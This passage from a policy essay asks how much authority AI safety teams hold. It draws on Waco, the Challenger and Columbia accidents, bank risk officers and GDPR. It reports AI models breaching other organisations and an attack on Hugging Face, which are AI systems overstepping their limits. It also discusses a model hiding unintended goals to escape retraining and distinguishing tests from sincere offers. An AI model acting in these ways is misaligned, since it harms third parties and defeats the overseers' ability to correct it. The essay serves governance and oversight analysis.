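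The other possibility is that leaders chose to stop after embarrassing incidents and could have carried on. This would fit OpenAI's record, since the company carried on despite the warnings in May and June and paused training on a large scale only after the attack on Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke at Astra's launch of having "to be willing to slow down", according to The Straits Times, which suggests a choice. Amodei also writes that Anthropic made its commitment to outside evaluators "voluntarily and unilaterally".

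Incidents alone do not explain every delay. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay to pretraining, and the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet came more than a year before the scandals of 2026. Anthropic may still have felt outside pressure in November, four months after admitting that its own models had breached other organisations. In his commentary on the essay, Zvi credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage. He adds that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

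The leaders of both companies appear to have kept the final say and become more willing to use it for safety. Their staff supplied much of the evidence and probably some of the pressure. But there is no public record in any of these cases of a safety team stopping something that the chief executive wanted to continue. A team could still have had the power to do so, since leaders who expected a veto might have backed down early.

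One documented stop that senior leaders opposed but could not reverse would be better evidence of safety teams' power than all the announcements so far. If leaders had refused other pauses that safety staff requested, the announced pauses would look much more like the leaders' choice. Neither company has published a list of such requests. It would also help to know when staff recommended stopping, because a recommendation they wrote before 20 July, when OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack, would mean something different from one they wrote afterwards.

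Small, routine stops may be better evidence of safety staff's authority than the famous ones. A chief executive can personally decide whether to pause the company's largest training run, but not whether to stop each of the many research jobs that its staff run. If safety staff regularly halt those jobs and no one overturns their decisions, they have authority that does not depend on the chief executive's involvement. OpenAI has not released figures on how often it has used its central system to stop work or how many of the alerts that led to a stop were false, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

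Restarts matter too, because someone who can start a pause but cannot block the restart has only a limited right to stop work. Nobody has said who approved OpenAI's restarts on 28 August and 1 October, or whether the head of safety could have refused. Anthropic must decide in January whether to restart. It has promised to wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress, but it has not said whether its safety team has to be satisfied or only its chief executive.

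## Can negotiators keep promises while colleagues act in parallel?

Safety staff sometimes make promises that only other teams can keep. They may promise a government institute two weeks with a finished model, or tell a model that the company will consider its objections. Police negotiators are in a similar position, because they talk to armed people while a separate team surrounds the building. The 1993 siege near Waco, Texas, is a well-documented case of the two teams interfering with each other.

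The siege began on 28 February, when agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) tried to arrest David Koresh, leader of a religious group called the Branch Davidians, and to search the group's compound. Four agents and an unknown number of Davidians died in the gunfight. The FBI took over the next day, and over the following weeks its negotiators talked 35 people into leaving. On 19 April the FBI pumped tear gas into the building, a fire broke out, and Koresh died along with more than 70 others. Independent arson investigators concluded that people inside had started the fire deliberately.

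### What happened after people came out

The negotiators tried to earn the Davidians' trust. They promised fair and dignified treatment to anyone who left, sent in milk as well as videotapes of the children who had already left, and let adults who had left call those inside and describe how the authorities were treating them. The tactical team, led by the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team, guarded the perimeter and tried to make life inside less comfortable.

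The table shows the departures alongside the pressure. It draws on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* (1993) and *Evaluation of the Handling of the Branch Davidian Stand-off in Waco, Texas* (Dennis, 1993), a separate review by Edward Dennis, a lawyer the department appointed.

| Date | Who came out | What the FBI did around the compound | What followed |
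|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February – 5 March | 21 children and two elderly women | Moved armoured vehicles closer from 1 March | Koresh threatened to fight, then agreed to keep sending children out |
| 9–10 March | Nobody | Cut the power on two nights and restored it each morning | Koresh refused to talk until the power came back |
| 12 March | A woman and a young man | Cut the power for good at 11.07 p.m. | Nobody left for seven days |
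| 14–18 March | Nobody | Shone floodlights at night; removed fuel tanks on the 18th, after a warning | Two men left on the 19th |
| 19–20 March | Two men | Turned the loudspeakers off for the Davidians' Sabbath | Seven people left on the 21st |
| 21 March | Seven adults | Cleared vehicles and played loud music | Koresh sent word that nobody would come out because of the music |
| 23 March | One man | Played chants, Christmas music and recorded negotiations overnight | No other Davidian left before the fire |
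| 25–28 March | Nobody | Removed vehicles and fences after each missed deadline | No Davidian left |

On the evening of 12 March, Koresh's deputy, Steve Schneider, said that three more people would come out the next day. Less than three hours later, the FBI cut the power. In the morning, Schneider told the negotiators that the three had been ready to leave but he no longer expected them to. Two of them came out a week later and the third on 21 March. When the FBI answered the departures of 19 March with a small courtesy instead, seven more people left within two days.

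This pattern supports the negotiators' view that rewards worked better than punishment, but a handful of episodes cannot prove it. The two men who left on 19 March did so the day after the tactical team took away the fuel tanks, so pressure did not always stop people from leaving. The negotiators suspected that Koresh had expelled the men for drinking his whisky. If so, their departure had little to do with the FBI's actions.

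Gary Noesner, who coordinated the negotiators until 25 March, remembers much the same sequence as the table shows. He told Amelia Spalter in an interview that his team would get people out, and the tactical team would then cut off the electricity. The negotiators would get somebody else out, and a tank would crush one of the Davidians' cars.

### What the negotiators' word was worth

Neither report mentions a promise that the power would stay on, but the power cut damaged the understanding that cooperation would be rewarded, which the negotiators' approach depended on. If each departure made life worse for the people who stayed, a negotiator who urged others to leave was giving them bad advice.

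Schneider and Koresh called the power cut an act of bad faith and threatened to end all contact. The negotiators blamed "their bosses". This may have saved some personal goodwill, but it also showed Schneider that the negotiators could not control what happened next. When the music began on 21 March, he complained that the FBI had punished the Davidians twice for letting people go. According to Dennis, some negotiators believed the Davidians had decided that the negotiators had no influence and that the FBI could not be trusted.

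On 22 March Jeffrey Jamar, the FBI's commander at the scene, offered in writing to let Koresh hold religious services in jail and broadcast his message to the world if everyone left by noon the next day. Jamar was in a better position to keep such a promise than any negotiator, but his letter arrived the day after the music started. Koresh reportedly threw it away and said he didn't believe any of it.

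The negotiators also depended on people outside the FBI. On 3 March the Davidians learned from CNN that prosecutors planned murder-related charges against the two women, aged 75 and 77, who had left the day before. The FBI persuaded the prosecutors to hold the women as witnesses instead, and by noon the negotiators could tell Schneider that the FBI had got the charges dropped, which seemed to reassure him. The reversal within hours may even have shown that the negotiators had some influence.

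Kathy Schroeder's departure on 12 March turned out worse. Two days later she phoned the compound and said the authorities were treating her well. On 27 March the Davidians heard that prosecutors would charge her with conspiracy to commit murder, and Schneider said he didn't think anyone else would come out after that. The prosecutors had good reason to bring charges over the deaths of four agents. But a negotiator who promises fair treatment needs to know what charges are coming, or the promise can look like a trick to the people who relied on it.

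The negotiators caused trouble for their colleagues too. The tactical team had spotted a heavy .50 calibre gun in a window and was planning its movements around it. The negotiators, who thought they were making everybody safer, told the Davidians to move the gun. Once the Davidians moved it, the tactical team no longer knew where it was pointing. Here the negotiators needed to give the tactical team notice, so better notice in the other direction would not have prevented the problem.

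### One commander for both teams

Having one person in charge of both teams did not prevent the conflict at Waco, where the negotiators and the tactical team both reported to Jamar. He ordered the power cut of 12 March himself, after the negotiators had advised against it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he wanted the people inside to have the same cold, wet night as the agents outside, and to show them that Koresh was not in full control. He did not think the cut had any lasting effect.

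On 12 March, then, the negotiators were consulted but overruled. Dennis found that on other occasions the FBI applied pressure without consulting them. The negotiators said that the first joint strategy meeting took place on 22 March, more than three weeks into the siege. Jamar said that he had listened to all sides, that strategy sessions had taken place, though not always with everyone present, and that he knew of no failure in communication. These accounts could both be accurate, because a commander who hears from each team separately can be well informed while the teams know little about each other's plans. Members of the Hostage Rescue Team complained of being "starved for information", and at one point they believed a false rumour that the negotiators had promised the Davidians steaks, which the rescue team would have to risk their lives to deliver.

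Alan Stone, a Harvard psychiatrist and one of the government's outside experts, is much harsher. In *Report and Recommendations Concerning the Handling of Incidents* (Stone, 1993), he argues that a strategy of mixed messages developed without any clear command decision. This is difficult to reconcile with Jamar's personal order on 12 March. It fits 21 March better, since the negotiators heard that the vehicles were being cleared to make the agents safer and also that they were being cleared to harass the Davidians. The reason matters because Dennis concludes that the FBI was right to put its agents' safety ahead of the negotiations. It is hard to see how safety could justify playing Tibetan chants, though it could justify clearing obstructions at an inconvenient moment.

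The negotiators and the FBI's behavioural experts also supported some forms of pressure. On 22 March the negotiators proposed removing vehicles if the Davidians missed a deadline, and using tear gas if that failed. Byron Sage, a senior negotiator, said his colleagues had asked for recordings of noises to keep the Davidians awake. The behavioural experts warned on 5 March that too much tactical pressure could cost lives, but their memo of 9 March recommended cutting off utilities and restoring them at irregular intervals. Stone's claim that the FBI ignored its own experts leaves out this second memo.

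Much of the negotiators' complaint was about timing. They objected to pressure straight after a concession, and to manoeuvres the tactical team carried out before anyone could use them in bargaining. A plan to remove a car can be a useful threat, but once the car is gone, negotiators can no longer offer to leave it in place in return for someone coming out. On 18 March they could at least warn Schneider before the armoured vehicles took the fuel tanks.

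### Notice to Washington

On 1 March, President Clinton approved a strategy of waiting and negotiating, and asked officials to tell him if it changed. This notice requirement was poorly suited to a strategy that changed in small steps. The FBI cut the power for a night, then for good, then added floodlights and music. None was obviously the change that the President needed to hear about. Stone believes that people higher up the chain of command did not clearly understand how much the strategy had changed. On 18 April, Attorney General Janet Reno told the President that she had approved the use of tear gas, and the operation began the next morning.

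Reno said she knew of no dissent from the gas plan. One of her senior officials had phoned Sage, and the call convinced the official that the negotiators saw no further hope of talking people out. The call was a sensible precaution, but the earlier disagreements had already helped create the situation Sage was assessing. Stone found it unclear whether anyone had told Reno about the advice the FBI rejected in March.

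She also seems to have believed that she could not stop the operation once it had begun. News On 6's *Sect could have been coaxed out, FBI figure told officials* reports that handwritten notes of an interview with her record officials telling her to "butt out after giving okay". The plan allowed 48 hours for the gas to work before the FBI began dismantling the building. But vehicles were knocking holes in it on the first morning, at first to create escape routes, while Sage told the people inside over a loudspeaker that this was not a lethal assault. The FBI did not intend one, but the Davidians had to judge his assurance by what the vehicles were doing to their home.

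### Might Koresh have refused to surrender anyway?

Dennis doubts that better coordination would have brought more people out. He concludes that Koresh planned his own death and his followers' deaths to fulfil a prophecy, and that whatever held the group together was stronger than force or reason.

Several facts support him. Koresh promised to surrender on 2 March if a Christian network broadcast his sermon. After the broadcast, a week before the first power cut, he said God had told him to wait. The last child to leave came out on 5 March, also before any power cut, and Koresh had begun to say that the remaining children were different because they were his own. Many of the adults who left remained loyal to him, so they may have been people he was willing to lose. Park Dietz, a psychiatrist advising the FBI, said as early as 2 March that Koresh would not come out voluntarily.

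The last week of March also gives Dennis some support. From 25 to 28 March the two teams finally worked together, with the negotiators setting a deadline each day and the tactical team acting when it passed, but nobody came out. This is a poor test of what earlier coordination might have achieved, though, because the Davidians had already spent two weeks learning that departures brought punishment.

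Stone argues that the FBI's pressure may have helped cause the mass suicide by confirming what Koresh had taught his followers to expect. Dietz wrote on 17 April that Koresh would still not leave, but he blamed the failure of the negotiations partly on other actions that had repeatedly undermined them. Noesner thinks more people could have been saved, according to TIME's *A Former FBI Negotiator on Waco and 30 Years of Standoffs*. Schneider claimed on 23 March that twenty people would have left by then without the power cuts, lights and music, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the FBI.

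When officials interviewed the negotiators after the fire, none thought that the power cut of 12 March had changed the final outcome, but some thought more people might have left if the FBI had held back on pressure. These views are compatible, since Koresh could have been set on dying while some followers could still have been persuaded to leave. Fewer people probably left because of the conflict between the teams, but nobody can say how many fewer. The conflict also prevented the FBI from learning how much negotiation could have achieved alone.

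### What officials proposed afterwards

The conflict between the two teams was the only substantive criticism in the official review, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Dennis said regular joint strategy meetings should probably be compulsory in a crisis. In *Lessons of Waco* (Heymann, 1993), Deputy Attorney General Philip Heymann proposed a command structure that would bring the tactical team, the negotiators and the behavioural experts under one strategy. The teams would train together so that each understood what the other could do.

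Heymann also proposed changing who took command. The head of the local FBI office traditionally ran the operation, as Jamar had. Heymann wrote that the FBI was already planning to train fifteen of its most senior field commanders with both teams, and that three or four of them would take charge of any major crisis, with the head of the local office as their deputy. One person could still overrule the negotiators, but that person would at least have practised working with them.

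He saw less need for change in Washington, where he thought the structure was generally right. He wrote that the senior FBI official responsible there already had advisers from both the rescue team and the negotiating team. If that was also true during the siege, someone who understood the negotiators' reasoning was close to the people reviewing Jamar's decisions. Even so, Stone found it unclear whether Reno had heard about the negotiators' objections.

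Heymann also wanted to double the Hostage Rescue Team to 100 and add negotiators at the FBI's base in Quantico. More negotiators would not have helped on 12 March, when the FBI had plenty of them but their commander disagreed with their advice. Representative Edwards, who led the House subcommittee that oversees the FBI, said the recommendations gave no assurance that a similar crisis would end differently. But Noesner told Spalter that the way his team organised itself at Waco set a standard that other negotiators now follow.

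### Promises to AI models

AI companies have begun to make promises to their own models. A company can have practical reasons to do this even if it doubts that a model has feelings or interests. It may want to know whether a model has goals its developers did not intend, but a model that expected retraining to remove such goals would have reason to hide them. Stastny and co-authors have proposed making deals with early misaligned models, which have unwanted goals but are not yet powerful enough to achieve them by force. The company would offer such a model something it wanted in exchange for honesty or useful work. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish have run an experiment that offered Claude a way to object.

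An offer like this depends on several teams. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it may object to its training and that the company will take the objection seriously. If the training team then treats each objection as a fault and trains the model to stop objecting, the researcher's sincere offer has become a trap. The training team may have meant no harm and may never have heard of the offer, just as the FBI's rescue team did not know what the negotiators had told the Davidians about the gun in the window.

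Testers are the most likely source of false promises. They often place models in invented situations, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A tester might promise a reward for confessing to bad behaviour, or promise that nobody will read the conversation, to see what the model does. Unlike the Branch Davidians at Waco, who could remember the previous power cut, a model usually starts a conversation with no memory of earlier ones. But published accounts of such tests can end up in the training data for new models, so a false promise to one model could make its successors more suspicious.

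A model can also become suspicious without knowing about any particular lie, if it knows roughly how common tests are. Suppose, as a made-up example, that testers make 99 false offers for every sincere one and all the offers look alike. The model should then give each offer a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the reward is worth ten times what the model would lose by being honest, the expected reward is only a tenth of that loss, so the model should keep quiet. Making ten times as many sincere offers would raise the chance to about 9 per cent, which is still slightly too low.

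A company could solve this more easily by reserving a special marker for sincere promises. If nobody used the marker in a test, a model informed of this could rely on every promise that carried it. One false promise for every nine sincere ones would reduce the chance that a marked promise was sincere to 90 per cent, which is still high enough for the model in the example to accept. But the company would probably make few sincere promises, so a single team could make the marker worthless by using it in a few hundred tests. The company would have to control who could use the marker and show models, or the people who train them, that it had kept its word before.

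Lukas Finnveden argues for honesty towards AIs on broadly similar grounds, because if a company lies to its models whenever this is convenient, they may not believe it when the truth is important. But a ban on all false statements would rule out many useful tests, which need fictional companies, fake passwords or invented emails. A narrower rule would let testers invent a setting but not make promises in the developer's name. This rule would still prevent some tests, including tests of how a model responds to a false offer from its developer. The company would have to decide whether the results of such tests were worth the loss of trust.

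### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic made a more concrete promise to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

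The people who interview a model cannot keep these promises alone. Storage staff must not delete the weights to save space. Security staff must protect the weights for years after the model stops bringing in revenue, even though each stored copy is another one an intruder could steal. If a court orders the company to destroy a model, or another company buys the business, lawyers will have to work out what happens to the promise. Product staff choose the retirement date, so they must tell the interviewers early enough to hold the interview.

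Some of these failures would be easier to repair than others. If product staff forget to mention a retirement, the interview can still take place late, unless somebody has deleted the only copy of the weights. A company could therefore protect the promise with little extra work by letting product staff retire models on their own authority but requiring a second team to approve any deletion of weights.

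### One commander, prior notice or a register of promises

At Waco, a single commander could settle disputes between the teams but did not protect the negotiators' promises. The same is true of an AI company, where the chief executive already runs both the safety team and the training team. A shared superior helps most when two teams discover a conflict and need a quick decision. She cannot resolve a conflict that nobody notices, and she may decide, as Jamar did, that something else matters more than the promise.

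Prior notice would have helped more with the accidents. If each team had told the other its plans, the negotiators would have left the gun alone or at least consulted the rescue team, and they could have used the planned removals of cars in bargaining. Notice would not have changed Jamar's mind on 12 March, since the negotiators knew about the power cut and argued against it. Notice also relies on people recognising that their plans affect somebody else's promise. An engineer who deletes old files to free storage has no reason to warn the staff who interview models unless he knows they made a promise about those files.

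He could find this out from a register of promises that any team could search before it acted. Each entry would give the exact words of a promise, who made it and to whom, when it expires, which teams could break it, and who may change it. In the fictional company, sales staff could have looked up the new model before they signed the contract for 1 June. They would have found that a government institute had been promised the finished model for two weeks before launch, and could have made the customer's date depend on that.

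The register should also constrain the people who make promises. Otherwise a negotiator could gain control over colleagues by promising that they would not touch the cars, and a safety researcher could do the same by promising a model that nobody would retrain it. If the team that must keep a promise has to agree to it first, negotiators will have less to offer but more confidence in each offer. In an urgent case, they could still promise to ask that team, which is less attractive to the other side but entirely within their power.

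The register would need to list both sincere offers to models and the false ones that testers plan to make. A researcher preparing a real deal could then avoid wording that a test had already used. The company would have to keep these entries away from the models, since a model that had read them could distinguish tests from real offers. It could have one person check for clashes instead of showing everybody the full list.

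Even a complete register would have missed the most damaging problem at Waco, because nobody had explicitly promised that departures would make life easier for the people who stayed. Negotiators would also have to record what they were encouraging the other side to expect. An entry such as "people who cooperate will be better off" would be too vague to rule out any particular act, but it would give negotiators grounds to ask for a delay of a day or two after people came out. On 12 March, a day would have been long enough to see whether the three people Schneider had mentioned would leave.

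## What protected safety staff in spaceflight, banking and data protection?

The negotiators at Waco could advise their commander, but he was free to ignore them. Some other organisations have changed how much protection such advisers get. NASA reorganised its safety staff after fatal accidents in 1986 and 2003. Banks differ widely in how much standing they give their risk officers, so researchers can compare the results. European law protects data protection officers from interference but lets managers reject their advice. Drug makers in the EU cannot sell a batch of medicine until a named expert certifies it.

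### The objection that Challenger's engineers lost

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C).

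At that moment Thiokol had something close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the company's advice not to launch but would not launch against it, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. So NASA could launch only if Thiokol changed its mind.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the conference call and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued strongly against launching, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision. He asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to launch without polling the engineers. When the call resumed,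 a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The engineers' objection had force only while their managers were willing to pass it on. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He had heard only that some people at Thiokol were worried and that the two organisations had resolved the matter. A veto for an AI company's safety team could fail in the same way if the head of the team withdrew an objection her specialists still held.

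The reversal also depended on which side had the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that this time his team felt it had to prove that the motor would not work, and could not do so. Boisjoly had said on the call that he couldn't quantify his concern. The evidence was mixed, since hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail that day.

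Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without such a rule. His point about timing was fair, but it meant that doubtful evidence led to a launch. If NASA had already barred flights outside its experience without good evidence that they were safe, the same doubts would have led to a delay.

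The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, and both he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Even if the discussion was calm, they knew what the customer wanted before it began.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to take the dispute to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, although Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting him. Late that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the seals. Mulloy explained that he considered the question resolved at his level. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have waited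 for warmer weather. Officials had already postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds, which makes his claim more credible, though he made it after the accident.

Staff can therefore lose the chance to escalate a disagreement as soon as somebody announces an agreement. AI companies could avoid this by telling the final decision-maker about every recommendation against a release, including any the safety team later withdrew.

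NASA had its own safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, of the chief engineer's staff of twenty, one person spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

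In 1983 the Johnson Space Center's own director of safety also proposed a change that ended most reporting of flight safety problems to the programme manager's office. He later said that the old requirements were unproductive and that he had wanted to streamline the system. In 1985, after serious damage to a seal, NASA placed a launch constraint (a formal reason not to fly) on later flights. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger, without Aldrich's knowledge. An AI company would have the same weakness if the manager of a training run could both record a safety condition and waive it.

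### Columbia's missing photographs

NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters in July 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office never had the direct authority that the Challenger commission had recommended, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency were still funded by the programmes they checked. The US General Accounting Office criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. Yet in its first briefings to the board, NASA described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem.

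The board was investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, and the damage destroyed the shuttle during its return on 1 February, killing the crew of seven. Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch but could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

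The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA staff made three separate requests for images of possible damage to the shuttle. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, wrote, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He emailed managers in his engineering department instead of using the mission's chain of command, and shuttle managers treated the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

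Two other managers had contacted the military themselves. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. Nobody she asked did, but she never asked the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal, though the managers had not meant it as an answer to them. According to a later NASA presentation, Rocha tried again through mission control and managers again refused, treating the request as "a dead issue".

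Managers wanted proof of danger before they would seek the images that engineers needed to find out whether there was any danger. According to notes from the time, Ham said NASA couldn't do anything even if it saw damage. NASA later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

Safety representatives attended the meetings at which engineers and managers discussed the strike, but were passive. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, heard about a possible request for images and deferred to the shuttle managers. If NASA's briefings described the formal rules accurately, he and his staff already had a stop right. They may have lacked the expertise or confidence to use it, or may not have thought it was their job to form a separate opinion.

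AI companies could learn more from the photographs than from the supposed right to stop work. A safety team that suspects a model of hiding an ability may need extra computing power to find out. If it must first persuade the research managers that the ability exists, it faces the same problem as the engineers. A company could instead give the team a modest reserve of computing power and the authority to order tests without having to justify them. An unnecessary test costs a company much less than an unnecessary halt, so it can grant the right to investigate more freely.

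### NASA's technical authority

In 2002, the year before the accident, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that an independent safety group hold one of "three keys" to every launch. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two, and all three would have to agree. The board thought the proposal was imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop preparations for a flight.

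The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main proposal was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Spaceflight Now published the powers this authority would have, and the table pairs some of them with their closest equivalents in an AI company.

| Power the board proposed | Closest equivalent in an AI company |
|---|---|
| Grant all waivers of technical standards | Approve every exception to the safety framework |
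| Decide what is an anomaly | Decide which incidents are serious |
| Own the hazard reporting systems | Control the records of incidents and test results |
| Verify independently that a shuttle is ready to launch | Check the safety case before a release |
| Receive funding directly from headquarters | Receive staff and computing power from the board of directors, not from research managers |

The authority would also have had no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to NASA's summary of the board's findings. Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

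The power to classify anomalies would be especially useful in an AI company. NASA's booster managers had stopped treating seal damage as an anomaly they needed to log, so it dropped out of the reports to Aldrich. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement in June 2026, when they let the hacking tests continue. Somebody outside the project would have had less reason to see either event as normal. The power to grant waivers is harder to transfer to an AI company, because it is only as strong as the standards being waived. NASA could require a part to work at a certain temperature. If an AI company's framework requires only a "strong argument" that a model is safe, its managers may never need a waiver.

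NASA first carried out the proposal by making its chief engineer the technical authority. He delegated the role to named experts, called technical warrant holders, responsible for particular systems. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, NASA moved much of this authority to the engineering leaders of its field centres, and its rules later set out separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health. The change put the authority closer to engineers who knew the hardware, but also closer to the centres that did the programmes' work. NASA had also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, describing it in its plan for resuming flights as a source of independent testing and analysis. Such a centre can investigate dissenters' questions when their own managers will not fund the work.

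Some of NASA's response may have been hasty. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, the agency endorsed the board's recommendations before working out whether the money needed for them would reduce more risk elsewhere.

In June 2006, under the new arrangements, O'Connor, still head of safety, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They put their objection on record, but said they did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return, since the astronauts could shelter on the space station if it damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew on 4 July and came back safely.

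The technical authority was not a veto. But O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle managers in 2003, told the administrator and the public in 2006 that he disagreed with them. The new rules may have encouraged him to speak up, or the deaths of seven astronauts may have been enough. Griffin knew which advice he was rejecting and publicly took responsibility for doing so, which is more than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires of the company's management.

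The shuttle's later record is too short to show whether the reforms made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by the time of the Columbia accident, and it then flew 22 more without a fatal accident before retiring the fleet in 2011. Even at the old accident rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. An AI company that reformed its safety team and then went a few years without a serious incident would have equally weak evidence that the reform had worked.

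### What the pay of bank risk officers predicts

Banks provide more data, because there are many of them and they lose money often. Most large banks now have a chief risk officer, who watches for dangers that could cause heavy losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured how strong this role was at large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Their 2010 working paper covered the 74 largest listed companies, and the published study uses data from 1995 to 2010.

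Ellul and Yerramilli combined six measures into one index. Four concern the officer: whether the company has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are the financial experience of the board's risk committee members and how often the committee meets. They weighted the six using principal component analysis, a statistical method that chooses weights so that the index captures as much as possible of the difference between companies.

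None of these measures shows whether the officer can forbid a trade. Pay and rank are in the index as signs of influence, because a company that pays its risk officer almost as much as its chief executive probably listens to that officer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the index is meant to measure real authority rather than formal authority.

Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better performance and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk here is the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Over the whole study period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

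This does not prove that powerful risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank might achieve little. Measuring the index a year before the risk makes it less likely that losses changed the officer's standing, but a cautious culture could still explain both. The bias could also run the other way, because a bank that planned to take large risks might hire a strong risk officer to manage them, which would hide some of the benefit.

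Other research is mixed. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. This supports the idea that independence matters, although a cautious board could again explain the result.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines large US banks over the same years as Ellul and Yerramilli's published study, and argues that appointing a chief risk officer encouraged banks to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that later proved dangerous. It suggests that risk officers tried to increase shareholder returns as well as control risk, and that traders watched their own risks less carefully once somebody else had the job. The two studies may not contradict each other,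 since one mainly measures how strong the role was and the other examines what happened when banks created it. Traders at a bank with a weak risk officer could become less careful even though the officer did little to restrain them.

Researchers at an AI company could fall into the same habit and stop asking whether an experiment is dangerous because they assume the safety team will object if it is. A rule that makes the research team responsible for reporting incidents would counter this better than one that leaves all monitoring to safety staff.

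Outsiders could build a similar index for AI companies by asking whether the head of safety is an executive, how her pay compares with the head of research's, and whether she reports to the board. Measuring the results would be much harder, because share prices reflect losses to shareholders, while much of the harm from an AI model might fall on other people. There are also only a few leading AI companies, and the worst events they worry about have never happened. The bank studies therefore give some reason to care about a safety officer's rank and reporting line, but no estimate of how much either would reduce the risk of a disaster.

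### The data protection officer's rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises on the law, monitors whether the organisation follows it and deals with the regulator. Article 38 sets out the organisation's obligations to the officer.

The organisation must involve its data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues concerning personal data. It must give the officer the resources the job requires and access to the data and the operations that use it. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may hold another post in the organisation only if it creates no conflict of interests.

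The regulation does not give the officer a veto. The organisation can reject the officer's advice, and it remains responsible for complying with the law. European regulators say in their guidance that an officer who disagrees with a decision should be able to tell top management, and they recommend that the organisation record its reasons for not following the advice.

The duty to involve the officer falls on the organisation, not only on the employee who starts a project. If the fictional AI company had owed its safety team the same duty, it would have breached that duty in March even if the engineer who connected the model had never heard of it. This would have given management a reason to train engineers and build a check into the coding tool.

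In 2023, data protection authorities across Europe jointly surveyed data protection officers and their organisations to test how well the rules work, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board's January 2024 report was positive about most officers' knowledge and about how clearly organisations had defined their tasks. But it also found that some officers had too few resources, too little independence or no regular access to top management. Respondents were describing their own compliance to a regulator, so the true position may be worse.

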